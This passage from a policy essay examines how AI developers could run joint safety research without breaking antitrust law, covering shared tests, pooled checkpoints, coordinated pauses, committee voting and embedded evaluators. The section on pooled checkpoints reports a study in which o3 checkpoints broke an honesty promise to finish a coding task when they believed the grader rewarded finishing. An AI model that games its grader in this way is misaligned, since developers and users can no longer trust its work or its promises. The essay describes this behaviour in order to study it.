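| Pooled training checkpoints to study reward-seeking | High | Poor if rivals receive the checkpoints | Low without special terms | Return for new terms |
| An agreement to delay releases | Not a research question | None | Depends on the law | Decline to rule on it |

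An incident report might record what a model did, what task it was working on, how staff noticed the problem and what they changed. If companies used a shared format, researchers could count and compare failures more easily. The format wouldn't reveal anything about a particular model, but rivals could learn from a completed report what an unreleased model can do and roughly when to expect it. The committee could approve the format and leave each company to decide which reports to send, or a neutral convener could remove names and hold reports back until a model is public.

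The definition of an incident might cause more trouble than secrecy. For example, a company whose models often cheat on coding tasks might prefer a definition that covers only harm to people outside the company. Every member could accept that definition without losing anything to a rival, but the resulting data would omit an important kind of failure.

For dangerous capabilities, developers could write test questions together and check that different laboratories get similar scores from the same model. The scores are more sensitive than the questions because a rival could use an unreleased model's score to roughly guess the model's general ability. In the data from Ren and colleagues, more capable models nearly always knew more that could help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The guess would be less reliable among today's leading models, which are probably closer together in ability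 than the 26 in that study. Still, each company would have good reason to run the test itself, or to send its score only to a body that builds no models.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this difficulty in 2025 by testing only models they had already released. Felstead calls that a potential shortfall and hopes for deeper collaboration so that companies can find problems earlier. The developers would also have to keep many of the questions private, because publishing them could help attackers and future models might learn the answers from the internet.

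### Pooled checkpoints to study reward-seeking

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to find out when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. One such behaviour, reward seeking, can arise during reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A reward-seeking model infers what the grader rewards and does that, even if its developers want something else. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way.

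*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task. A large difference between the copies meant that beliefs about the grader were driving the choice.

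They tried this on an early and a late checkpoint from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences unrelated to safety, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more often as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party, such as users or the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

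In the o3 result, training for capability seems to have made a model less trustworthy, whereas Ren and colleagues found that truthfulness improved with capability. A fix could still be commercially valuable, because customers don't want a coding assistant that writes whatever will pass the tests. Solving a safety problem can therefore make a model more capable, even if the problem itself is separate from capability.

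The study covered one company's training run, and the released o3 had further training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a training-course participant's attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish checkpoints. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, for the habit to develop, or something unusual about o3's training may have caused the effect. Checkpoints from several frontier developers would help settle the question, but outsiders can't get them without the companies' consent.

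Such data could also test a theory. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a trick that works for only one kind of task is less useful when the tasks vary, while working out what the grader wants can help with all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its authors came from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, so employees of two competing developers have already worked together on this subject. However, the wider research agenda belongs to the Apollo authors alone, and the paper warns readers not to attribute their views to the other organisations. It is also much easier to arrange for developers to write a theory paper together than to exchange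 models.

A committee would probably rate the scientific merit of pooled checkpoints highly, but it would have to refuse them under a literal reading of the exclusion rule. A checkpoint is a working model, so a rival that had one could run it, study it and train its own model on the outputs. A series of checkpoints would also show how much each stage of training had added. Every additional copy is another target for thieves, which is the kind of opportunity for harm that Bucknall and colleagues consider.

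The adiponectin project dealt with a similar problem by blinding its data. AI developers could keep their checkpoints in-house and each run the same experiment on them, perhaps using checkpoints from a model they had already replaced. They would send the differences in behaviour to a neutral convener, which would publish the pattern without company names. OpenAI's work with Apollo shows that a developer will let an organisation without a competing product take part in research on unreleased checkpoints.

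Blinding would limit what researchers could learn here too. To test whether varied training causes reward-seeking, they need to know which tasks each company used and in what proportions, which is some of the information developers most want to hide. If the convener removed it, researchers could measure how common reward-seeking is but learn little about its cause, just as the adiponectin team could not properly study the effect of dose. The committee could start with the simple survey and ask for training details only if several companies found the same trend.

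### An agreement to delay releases

Frontier developers might agree that if one company's model fails a safety test, they will all hold back similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. This could reduce the pressure on a careful company to release first. But it is a decision about output (what companies will supply to customers and when) rather than research.

Like IMI's project on rewards for antibiotics, the agreement might pass if the only test were whether a project favoured one company over its rivals. But customers would wait longer for new products, and antitrust law exists partly to protect them from that kind of arrangement between competitors.

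US courts judge agreements between rivals in two main ways. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves, without weighing the reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing the benefits to competition with the harm. Felstead applies this distinction to four forms of pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023):

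- A company pauses by its own decision, perhaps under public pressure. Without an agreement, this raises little antitrust concern.
- Companies sign a contract to pause together. This carries a considerable risk, because a court could treat it as a restriction of output and refuse to weigh its benefits.
- Companies each sign an agreement with the same outside auditor and promise to pause if any model fails. One firm's failure would still stop another firm's work, but an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
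- A law or regulation requires the pause. Companies that comply with it do not break antitrust law.

A research committee's approval can't make a contract to pause lawful. Its scientists may be able to judge whether a test detects a dangerous ability, but they have no authority to decide how long the public should wait for a product. The committee's minutes might even hurt the companies by recording the agreement that a prosecutor or a rival would otherwise have to prove.

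The committee could still help by developing the test and publishing what different scores mean. Each company would then decide alone what to do about a bad result, or a legislature could write the test into law. Felstead also suggests that Congress could permit joint pauses in narrow circumstances, with a specific danger as the trigger, a time limit and a review procedure.

### What approval is worth to a competition authority

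A committee's approval can serve as evidence that companies had a genuine research purpose and limited what they shared, but it does not give them immunity. If the committee recorded why a project needed each piece of information, who would see it, and why combined figures would not be enough, an investigator could check that record against what the companies did. The evidence would be stronger if some of the people who approved the project had no stake in the companies. Approval under criteria that don't mention competition, such as the AI Safety Fund's, would be weak evidence.

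In the United States, such records are more clearly useful under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which lets companies avoid triple damages by notifying the government of a joint venture. The Act also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research. Felstead thinks it would probably cover joint work on safety tests and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But it covers only people making or carrying out a contract, so an informal understanding between engineers may not qualify. It excludes exchanges about prices, costs or marketing unless the venture reasonably requires them, which a careful committee record could help show. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so no record could bring an agreement to delay releases within it.

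The Act also covers organisations that write voluntary standards if their procedures are open, balance different interests and provide for due process, appeals and consensus. This protection does not extend to the companies taking part. A standards authority run by three developers would therefore have a legal reason to include other interests, and its members could still be sued for what they agreed there.

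Companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. A project involving all the leading AI developers would have had trouble meeting either condition. The agencies had not replaced the guidelines when Felstead wrote in November 2025. He urged them to do so and to add explicit protection for AI safety research.

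Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter explaining how the department would probably respond to a planned project. A plan that a committee had already examined would suit such a request because it would state the project's purpose, its members and the limits on sharing. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would fully protect the companies, since customers and competitors could still sue and a later administration may change its priorities.

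An exemption from Congress would be more secure. In 2015 Congress exempted exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law, and by May 2025 the Law Reform Institute had drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. Felstead supports that approach. The draft would suit incident reports and jailbreaks well, but it covers any "information or assistance" meant to reduce such a risk, which is so broadly worded that a company might argue it includes details of a rival's next model.

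### How technical meetings became a cartel

The European Commission's decision on car emissions in July 2021 shows how technical cooperation can become unlawful. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can use more of the liquid between refills and clean its exhaust more thoroughly.

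The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They had also exchanged sensitive information about their plans, so each knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology made this possible. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, without any price-fixing or division of markets.

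The Commission objected to only some of what the carmakers had done together. It told them they could lawfully standardise the tank's filler opening, set quality standards for the liquid and develop dosing software. Much of that work would have passed a drug committee's precompetitive test. The agreement on tank sizes came out of the same technical cooperation and wouldn't have given any member an advantage over the others.

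AI developers could make the same mistake with a joint safety test. They may have good reason to agree on how to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack. But if they also agreed not to run more tests or build stronger safeguards than the common standard required, they would be restricting competition in safety. A committee could reduce this risk by treating every standard as a minimum and refusing to discuss how far each company plans to exceed it.

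## Who should sit on such a committee and who should vote

Employees of AI developers know best whether a joint safety project would expose their company's commercial secrets, but they also have an incentive to call a subject sensitive when it is awkward for the company. For example, a developer that suspected its model of seeking reward could object that a study of training checkpoints would reveal its methods. The objection might be true, but nobody outside the company could check it without seeing those methods. However, a committee with no company members might approve projects that revealed more than it realised, or projects for which no developer would provide data.

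Part of the difficulty comes from asking one group of people to settle several different questions in a single vote.

### Four tasks for different people

A committee has to judge scientific merit, judge competitive sensitivity, protect the public interest and check that a project is legal.

Researchers in the field can judge a project's merit, including whether an experiment could answer its question, even if they don't work for a developer. But company researchers may know that someone has already tried the experiment and failed.

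Only the company has the facts needed to judge how sensitive its information is, but it doesn't have to make the decision. It could describe in writing what a rival would learn, how the rival could use it and how long the information would stay valuable. People who don't work for any developer would then decide whether the harm to the company was serious, and whether blinding, delay or a narrower question would prevent it. A company would find it harder to exaggerate in a detailed statement than in a general complaint about confidentiality.

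The committee needs members who defend the public interest, because rivals can reach agreements that benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. IMI's project on rewards for new antibiotics raised this risk. These members should also ask whether a project's results would be dangerous to publish.

The committee should rely on lawyers' advice, rather than a vote, to determine whether a project is legal. The neutral convener's lawyers are better placed to give that advice than any one company's, as FNIH's were in the Biomarkers Consortium.

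That consortium's steering committees judged a concept's scientific merit and commercial sensitivity together at first review. A member could therefore criticise a proposal's science when the real objection was that the project might affect their company's product. Voting on merit and sensitivity separately, with a reason given for each vote, would make this harder.

### How drug consortia divided the votes

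The Pistoia Alliance, which drug companies founded to improve research software and data standards, gave votes only to drug and biotechnology companies. The Critical Path Institute refused money from regulated firms and gave patients a vote.

*Initiation of a global consortium* (Sadda, Wykoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer consortium, a non-profit set up in California in 2023, which pools eye scans to study how age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of sight loss in older people, gets worse. Drug companies pay most of the running costs, clinics and universities supply the scans, and imaging companies supply software. All three groups sit on the steering committee, which admits new members and approves research proposals, but the imaging companies can't vote.

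| Body | Who votes | What the rule protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistoia Alliance | Drug and biotechnology companies | Control by the companies that will use the results | Ignoring harm to suppliers or the public |
| Critical Path Institute | Members including patients; regulated firms can't give money | Independence from companies whose products regulators judge | Dependence on governments and charities for money |
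| Macular degeneration consortium | Drug companies and clinicians | Control by those who provide the money and the scans | Standards that harm imaging companies; no seats set aside for patients |
| Biomarkers Consortium | Committee members from several sectors; each founder also has a veto | Founders' freedom to stay out of projects that conflict with their missions | One founder blocking a useful project without giving a good reason |
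| IMI2 | The European Commission and EFPIA, with half the votes each and a 75 percent threshold | Each side against subjects the other wants to impose | Either side keeping a subject out; scientists can only advise |

Much of the data came in manufacturers' own formats, and the consortium converted the scans to a common one. Shared formats help researchers compare patients, but they may also make it easier for a clinic to change suppliers, so the imaging companies risked losing customers. The companies had a seat but no vote, so they could warn the other members about technical problems but could not vote to protect their formats.

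Most of these bodies gave votes to whoever brought money, data or political authority. The same approach in AI would favour frontier developers, which have the models and much of the money. The Critical Path Institute's rule on funding may therefore be more useful than its vote for patients. Other members can outvote a patient, but a host that takes no money from the companies can refuse them without losing its budget.

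The macular degeneration consortium also found a good substitute for a veto. Clinics keep ownership of their scans, allow access only for approved analyses and can withdraw the data at any time. Researchers have to work on the consortium's cloud servers and can't download the images. A clinic can protect its own data but can't stop others from contributing theirs. If AI developers had the same right, one company could keep its checkpoints out of a study while its rivals went ahead.

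### The case for each seat

The arrangement in the table is an illustration based on the drug consortia's experience, not a published proposal. A veto here means the power to stop a whole project. Every developer would keep control of its own models and data.

| Group | Seat | Vote | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety researchers | Yes | On merit | No |
| Company lawyers | By invitation | No | No |
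| Independent academics | Yes | On merit, sensitivity and the public interest | No |
| Government AI institutes | Yes | On merit, sensitivity and the public interest | Only over dangerous information |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | On merit and sensitivity | No |
| Civil society | Yes | On the public interest | No |
| Smaller developers | A shared seat | On merit | No |

A committee without company safety researchers might fund work that a developer had already finished. Giving these researchers a vote would also make their employers more likely to carry out the projects they had helped choose. But each of them is paid by one of the competing developers and often owns shares in it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard for outside evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Barring company researchers from voting on whether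 a project is sensitive would limit the conflict and still let them judge the science. Giving each company a veto might persuade a nervous one to join, but any one of five or six developers could then block research on a fault they all share.

Company lawyers should attend some discussions because they can spot a problem with a contract while it's still easy to fix. Giving them a vote or a veto is harder to justify, because a lawyer whose job is to avoid risk has little reason to support an unusual project. The best argument for it is that companies may not sign anything without their lawyers' approval, but a company can refuse to sign even if its lawyer has no vote. Someone needs the power to stop a meeting if the discussion turns to release dates or to how far each company plans to exceed a safety standard, and the convener's own lawyer could have that power.

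Independent academics have no model to sell and can judge how sensitive a project is if they sign a confidentiality agreement. IMI's scientific advisers could comment on topics that companies had drafted but could not vote on them, which is an argument for giving academics votes. Academics also compete for grants, and many AI specialists have ties to developers, so the committee would have to choose them carefully. A veto would give them power against a bloc of companies, but it would also let one reviewer stop a project over personal taste, so a majority of independent votes would be better protection.

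Government AI institutes can handle dangerous information that a university may be unable to keep secure. The UK AI Security Institute already tests advanced models and chooses projects for the Alignment Project, so it has experience relevant to voting on projects. But its priorities may change with the government, and companies may say less in front of officials who could later help regulate them. The case for a veto is strongest when a project might help someone make a biological weapon, because a security agency may know of a danger it can't explain to the rest of the committee. A veto that could be used for any reason, like the one the Biomarkers Consortium's founders had, would also let a government stop research that embarrassed it.

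Outside evaluators may have worked inside several developers, so they could recognise when a company was guarding a method that its rivals already used. This is a good reason to give them a vote on sensitivity. But an evaluator could lose access to a developer's models by voting against it, and evaluators may also want to carry out the projects the committee approves. A veto would let an evaluator act on confidential information, although nobody could then check its reasons.

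Civil society groups, such as consumer and civil rights organisations, can represent people affected by the results. ReAct, the network on antibiotic resistance, left IMI's rewards project after objecting to recommendations that its partners had submitted. Its experience suggests that a seat without a vote may not be enough. It is hard to decide which groups to invite and to find members with technical knowledge, and those members would have to keep secrets about companies they criticise in public. A veto could protect a minority that the other members ignored, but it would give one organisation control over all the others' research. A right to publish a dissent would give the minority much of the same protection.

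Smaller AI developers could share one seat, which would keep the committee small. They would notice if a common test cost more than they could afford, much as a firm that sells blood tests might notice that a free standard threatened its business. A vote on a project's merit shouldn't give them access to the leading developers' data, because they could learn a lot from it. A veto would protect them against standards designed to exclude them, but a company that had fallen behind could also use it to delay the leaders.

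Membership fees could keep out smaller developers even if they were eligible to join. According to the Institute of Medicine, SEMATECH initially charged members 1 percent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A percentage is fair to a small company, but many AI start-ups would be unable to afford a $1 million minimum.

The threshold for approval matters as much as the list of voters. Suppose a committee has 12 votes and needs eight to approve a project. The other members can approve a project on their own if developers hold four votes, but they need at least one developer's vote if developers hold five.

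Approval wouldn't force a developer to hand over data, but it would make a refusal easier to see. The committee could report that it had approved a study of checkpoints and that no company had supplied any. In IMI, a subject that no company wanted usually didn't become a topic, so there was no refusal to report.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on each frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model just before release isn't enough, because a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally and because the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring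 and procedures.

Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), six METR employees started work at the company in October, and Anthropic can't veto their reports. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

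The terms below come from METR's published work on Anthropic, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements by Apollo Research and OpenAI quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
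| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Its own findings, with no company veto | Two reports; anything learned from talking to staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | Its own report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
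| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

The companies chose all these evaluators, and OpenAI also shaped the questions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gave OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. This arrangement resembles IMI's, where companies wrote the topics and outsiders worked within them. METR had more freedom in one OpenAI assessment, where it could set its own priorities once it and OpenAI had agreed on the training run and the access.

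METR's work on Anthropic is the clearest evidence so far of how redaction affects a public report. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep its confidential information from helping competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

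Anthropic's reason for redacting is both commercial and safety-related. A training method that helped a rival would reduce Anthropic's lead and might also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Both concerns could be sincere, but a reader can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. A research committee would face the same problem whenever a developer said that sharing data would be both commercially harmful and unsafe.

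METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could therefore reach its own verdict, although Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence others could see.

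In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September, before the team started work, that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally count as a conflict of interest. He also objected that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR's public disagreement is some evidence that it could act independently, but it doesn't address the objection that Anthropic could revoke its authority.

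Refusing AI companies' money does not make an organization fully independent of them. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it significant free access to their models. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Neither could do this work if the companies withdrew access.

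Goodfire's role is less independent. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work could still make models safer, but Goodfire would have an obvious conflict of interest if it had to rule on whether OpenAI was exaggerating the sensitivity of its data.

OpenAI's access terms also disappointed many safety researchers, who thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that evaluators would get employee-level access, but Transluce said its own access wasn't comparable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if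 their findings have little influence on decisions.

An earlier METR project is closer to what a joint committee would need. Beginning in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, after each company had approved what non-public information the public report could disclose. The four rivals were therefore willing to share information with METR that they weren't sharing with one another.

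An evaluator that works with several developers could help a committee check claims that a method is sensitive. If a developer said that a monitoring method was secret, the evaluator might know that two rivals already used it. Even a ruling that the method wasn't sensitive could reveal something about those rivals, so the evaluator would need their consent to use what it knew. The committee should choose the evaluator and guarantee its appointment for a fixed period, so that a developer couldn't end the arrangement after an unwelcome ruling.

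### Conflicts, terms, reasons and appeals

Members should declare jobs, shares, grants, free computing and close personal relationships, and leave the room before any vote in which they have a stake. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But every frontier developer would have a stake in a proposal to pool checkpoints, so the recusal rule would exclude all the company members. The companies could first state their concerns and answer questions, then let the other members decide on sensitivity.

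Fixed terms would protect members who made unpopular decisions. For example, members could serve for three years, with a third of the seats changing each year, and no company or funder would be able to dismiss anyone over a vote. The founding members of the macular degeneration consortium looked for further members themselves. This is practical for a new body but can keep control within one circle of colleagues. A committee on AI could let each sector choose its own representatives instead. It might also bar members from working for a developer for a year after judging its claims, although some good candidates would then decline to serve.

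The committee should publish a short reason for every refusal, which the Biomarkers Consortium does not do. The reason could be weak science, commercial harm, danger to the public, legal problems or lack of money. Full explanations could reveal secrets, and with only five or six large developers, even "one member objected" might identify a company's plans. The committee could therefore publish the category of reason promptly and the details later, once the models concerned are public or obsolete.

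A committee could adopt two more rules based on the evaluators' agreements. Apollo Research is allowed to explain how redactions limit its conclusions, and a committee could likewise say when it had relied on evidence that it couldn't publish. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable, and a committee could similarly refuse to count embarrassment as commercial harm.

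Applicants also need a way to appeal. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. This is better than leaving the dispute with the staff who made the first decision, but both stages are still inside the OpenAI organisation. Appeals from a joint research committee should go to a few people who took no part in the original vote and have no ties to a developer. They could see the confidential evidence and either uphold the refusal or send the proposal back with suggested terms, but they couldn't order a company to share its data.

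Appeals would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days, because a long delay could make a study of a particular model useless. Knight and colleagues warn that members with hidden agendas may close a discussion too early or slow down a project that is ready to proceed. They advise asking why someone suddenly wants more action or more deliberation. A member who wants extra time should therefore have to say what information is missing and when it will arrive.
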